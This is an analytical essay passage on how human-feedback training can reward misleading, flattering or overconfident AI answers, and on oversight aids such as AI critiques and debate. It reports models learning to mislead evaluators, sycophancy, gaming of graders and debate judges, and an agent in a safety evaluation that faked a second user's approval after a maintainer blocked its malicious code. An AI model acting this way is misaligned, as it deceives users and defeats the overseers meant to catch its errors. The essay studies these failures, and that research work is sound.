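| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that people approved) rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming. After the first kind of training, people judged the reading answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

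People seemed to try at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the original and trained models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewers had written but only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set.

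### The challenge to this result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF produced these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the training software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model wasn't given the story. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only favor arguments that sounded plausible.

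They fixed the version that used general preferences by giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, switching to a newer language model, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. Its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, though, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

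According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. People in a hurry do approve answers without reading the source. But the original paper doesn't mention that the software had cut the stories, and a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. They found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun the programming experiment.

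If people approved 70% of the repaired model's wrong answers, as they did in the original study, they would accept a wrong answer to about 20% of questions (28% × 70%). Before training, the figure would have been about 24% (51% × 47%). People would be slightly better off overall, although the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

Both results fit the idea that training increases whatever earns approval most easily. The model learned to argue better when neither it nor the reward model could identify the right answer, but giving them the story made being right an easier way to earn reward. Wen and colleagues also report that models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. Their study is good evidence that training can produce errors that fool people when the reward can't measure quality, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary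 RLHF.

### Confidence, agreement and length

Other studies show what makes an answer appealing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, or gave no instruction about tone. Paid online workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then checked the answers for factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

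| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to the workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each tone, so the differences they found between tones could be due to chance. The gap between the workers' and researchers' figures for assertive answers is too large to be due to chance. The cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

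When other workers rated the answers' overall quality, a factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal to answer. Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68, although good answers may also sound more assertive. People preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing the influence of length has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which two methods of removing it made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences, especially for requests that called for a long answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another. For example, if a developer stops rewarding length, a model may still gain approval through flattery.

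People also reward agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite a 2023 finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that preference data can favor answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a flattering AI's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Kirk and colleagues found in the PRISM-X experiment that training on people's ratings also made models more flattering.

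People may choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone looking for company might reasonably choose it, but a developer would be wrong to treat that choice as a judgment of the advice.

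Naveed and Fain made three versions of a language model by varying its instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, another was told to put agreement first, and the third got no special instructions. The researchers had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day workweek with one version. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept false answers. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the version told to put agreement first.

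Yet people were least satisfied with the accurate version, rating it 3.76 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. They also found it less respectful. Extra flattery did not raise the ratings further, perhaps because the model already agreed with people so often. People rated discussions of opinions, while the accuracy scores came from factual questions, so the study doesn't show that people preferred false answers. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone.

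People might have described their goal better than they judged the answers here. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness more often than for any other quality in an AI. Someone who wants the truth can still enjoy agreement, and a system trained only on their ratings would learn to agree more.

### A flattering model that passed its tests

This problem has reached the public at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery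 in check.

Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests of behavior looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The company's published guidelines already discouraged flattery, but its release checks did not test for it, so the company had no measure of flattery to weigh against the users' approval. The experts' unease was also a judgment, and it proved a better guide than the users' reactions even though the experts could not fully explain it.

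In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton are concerned that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

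One of his examples came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the person who maintained the code blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent had faked another person's approval of its work, which goes further than making the work look good.

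### More time and more expertise

One response is to give judges more time. The stories in Wen and colleagues' study averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and evaluators had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of that at an ordinary speed. Other people had worked out the correct answers without a time limit, so people can find these errors. But the study did not test whether its own evaluators would have found them with more time.

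Paying people to be careful may not be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels for tables of emissions data. Bonuses for the best performers did not make people more accurate. Requiring them to correct the errors they reported raised accuracy only from 66% to 68%.

Expertise can help, as the GPT-4o case suggests. Hosking and colleagues found many errors that ordinary workers had missed, though they may also have spent longer on each answer. But expertise does not fully protect evaluators, since those in the programming study were experienced too. It is also unclear who would count as an expert on another person's values.

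### Critiques written by AI

An AI can also search for flaws on a judge's behalf. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Someone critiquing a draft statement of values might likewise notice a bad principle more easily than a missing one.

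Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter when most of a draft is sound. Suppose 5 of 100 principles are flawed, and a critic objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the others. On average, it will raise 4.5 correct objections and 28.5 mistaken ones, so only about one in seven will be correct. The critic will still help someone who checks each objection carefully, but trusting it will lead people to reject many good principles.

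A shared critique can also lead judges to make the same errors. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people who relied on the same AI critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but if a critique does move everyone toward the same view, their agreement will look like independent support.

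### Debate between AIs

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers so that each might expose the other's errors, and a person decides between them. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Someone asked to approve an AI's draft is in a similar position to a person listening to that adviser, since they hear only the case for the draft.

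Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. In a 2023 study, debate worked better than a single adviser when the AI systems could see a text hidden from the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser in that study happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

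Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. They chose between two specific statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| What people received | Right before | Right after |
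|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. People who read a debate and then guessed would have risen from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of the improvement to 57.6%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate alone, so with the margin of error, the 57.6% could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. That range includes 50%, so it doesn't rule out guessing, although the voting results are harder to explain that way.

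People who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Discussing the answer afterwards did not make people more accurate, so a developer may do better to collect separate votes.

AI systems can also learn to exploit debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI systems trained through debate learned tricks that worked on the AI judge. Another study that year found that training through debate led to less of this gaming than training on an AI judge's ratings. Both findings concern AI judges, so people might resist the same tricks or fall for others.

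### When there is no answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could count errors because they knew the right answers. A passage supports one answer better than another, and a program passes its tests or fails them. Nobody could calculate a false positive rate for proposed values in the same way, because someone would first have to decide which proposals were wrong.

A critic can still check parts of a draft. If it includes the claim that most people regret working long hours, the critic can look for evidence. The critic can also show that two principles conflict, or find a case where the reader rejects what a principle implies. But when someone accepts a principle and all its known consequences, there may be no further fact that could show they are mistaken.

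Debate is also harder to interpret on questions of values. Its supporters expect the truth to be easier to defend than a lie, but two people can honestly defend incompatible views about whether an AI should respect a patient's wishes or protect the patient's health. If a debate changes someone's mind about the history of supersonic aircraft, researchers can check whether the person moved toward the truth, but on the question about the patient they can record only that the person's mind changed.

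Researchers could test how much approval depends on presentation by having a second AI rewrite every draft in the same plain style and at the same length. They would then check that the rewritten principles gave the same verdicts as the originals. If 90% of people approved the original and only 60% approved the plain version, the wording would account for at least 30 percentage points of the approval. In the selection model, reducing the spread of appeal from 3 to 1 raises the favorite's expected quality from 0.8 to 1.8, a much larger gain than 100 times as many options would bring.

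Even this test can't separate good persuasion from bad. Clear writing may help people understand a principle they would endorse anyway, and a good argument can give them a reason to change their minds. A follow-up could tell people how the AI chose its wording, show them the best objections it left out and ask a week later whether they still approve. Those who withdraw their approval had probably relied on the presentation, while those who keep it may have found a value they hold or may still be missing the objection that would have changed their minds.
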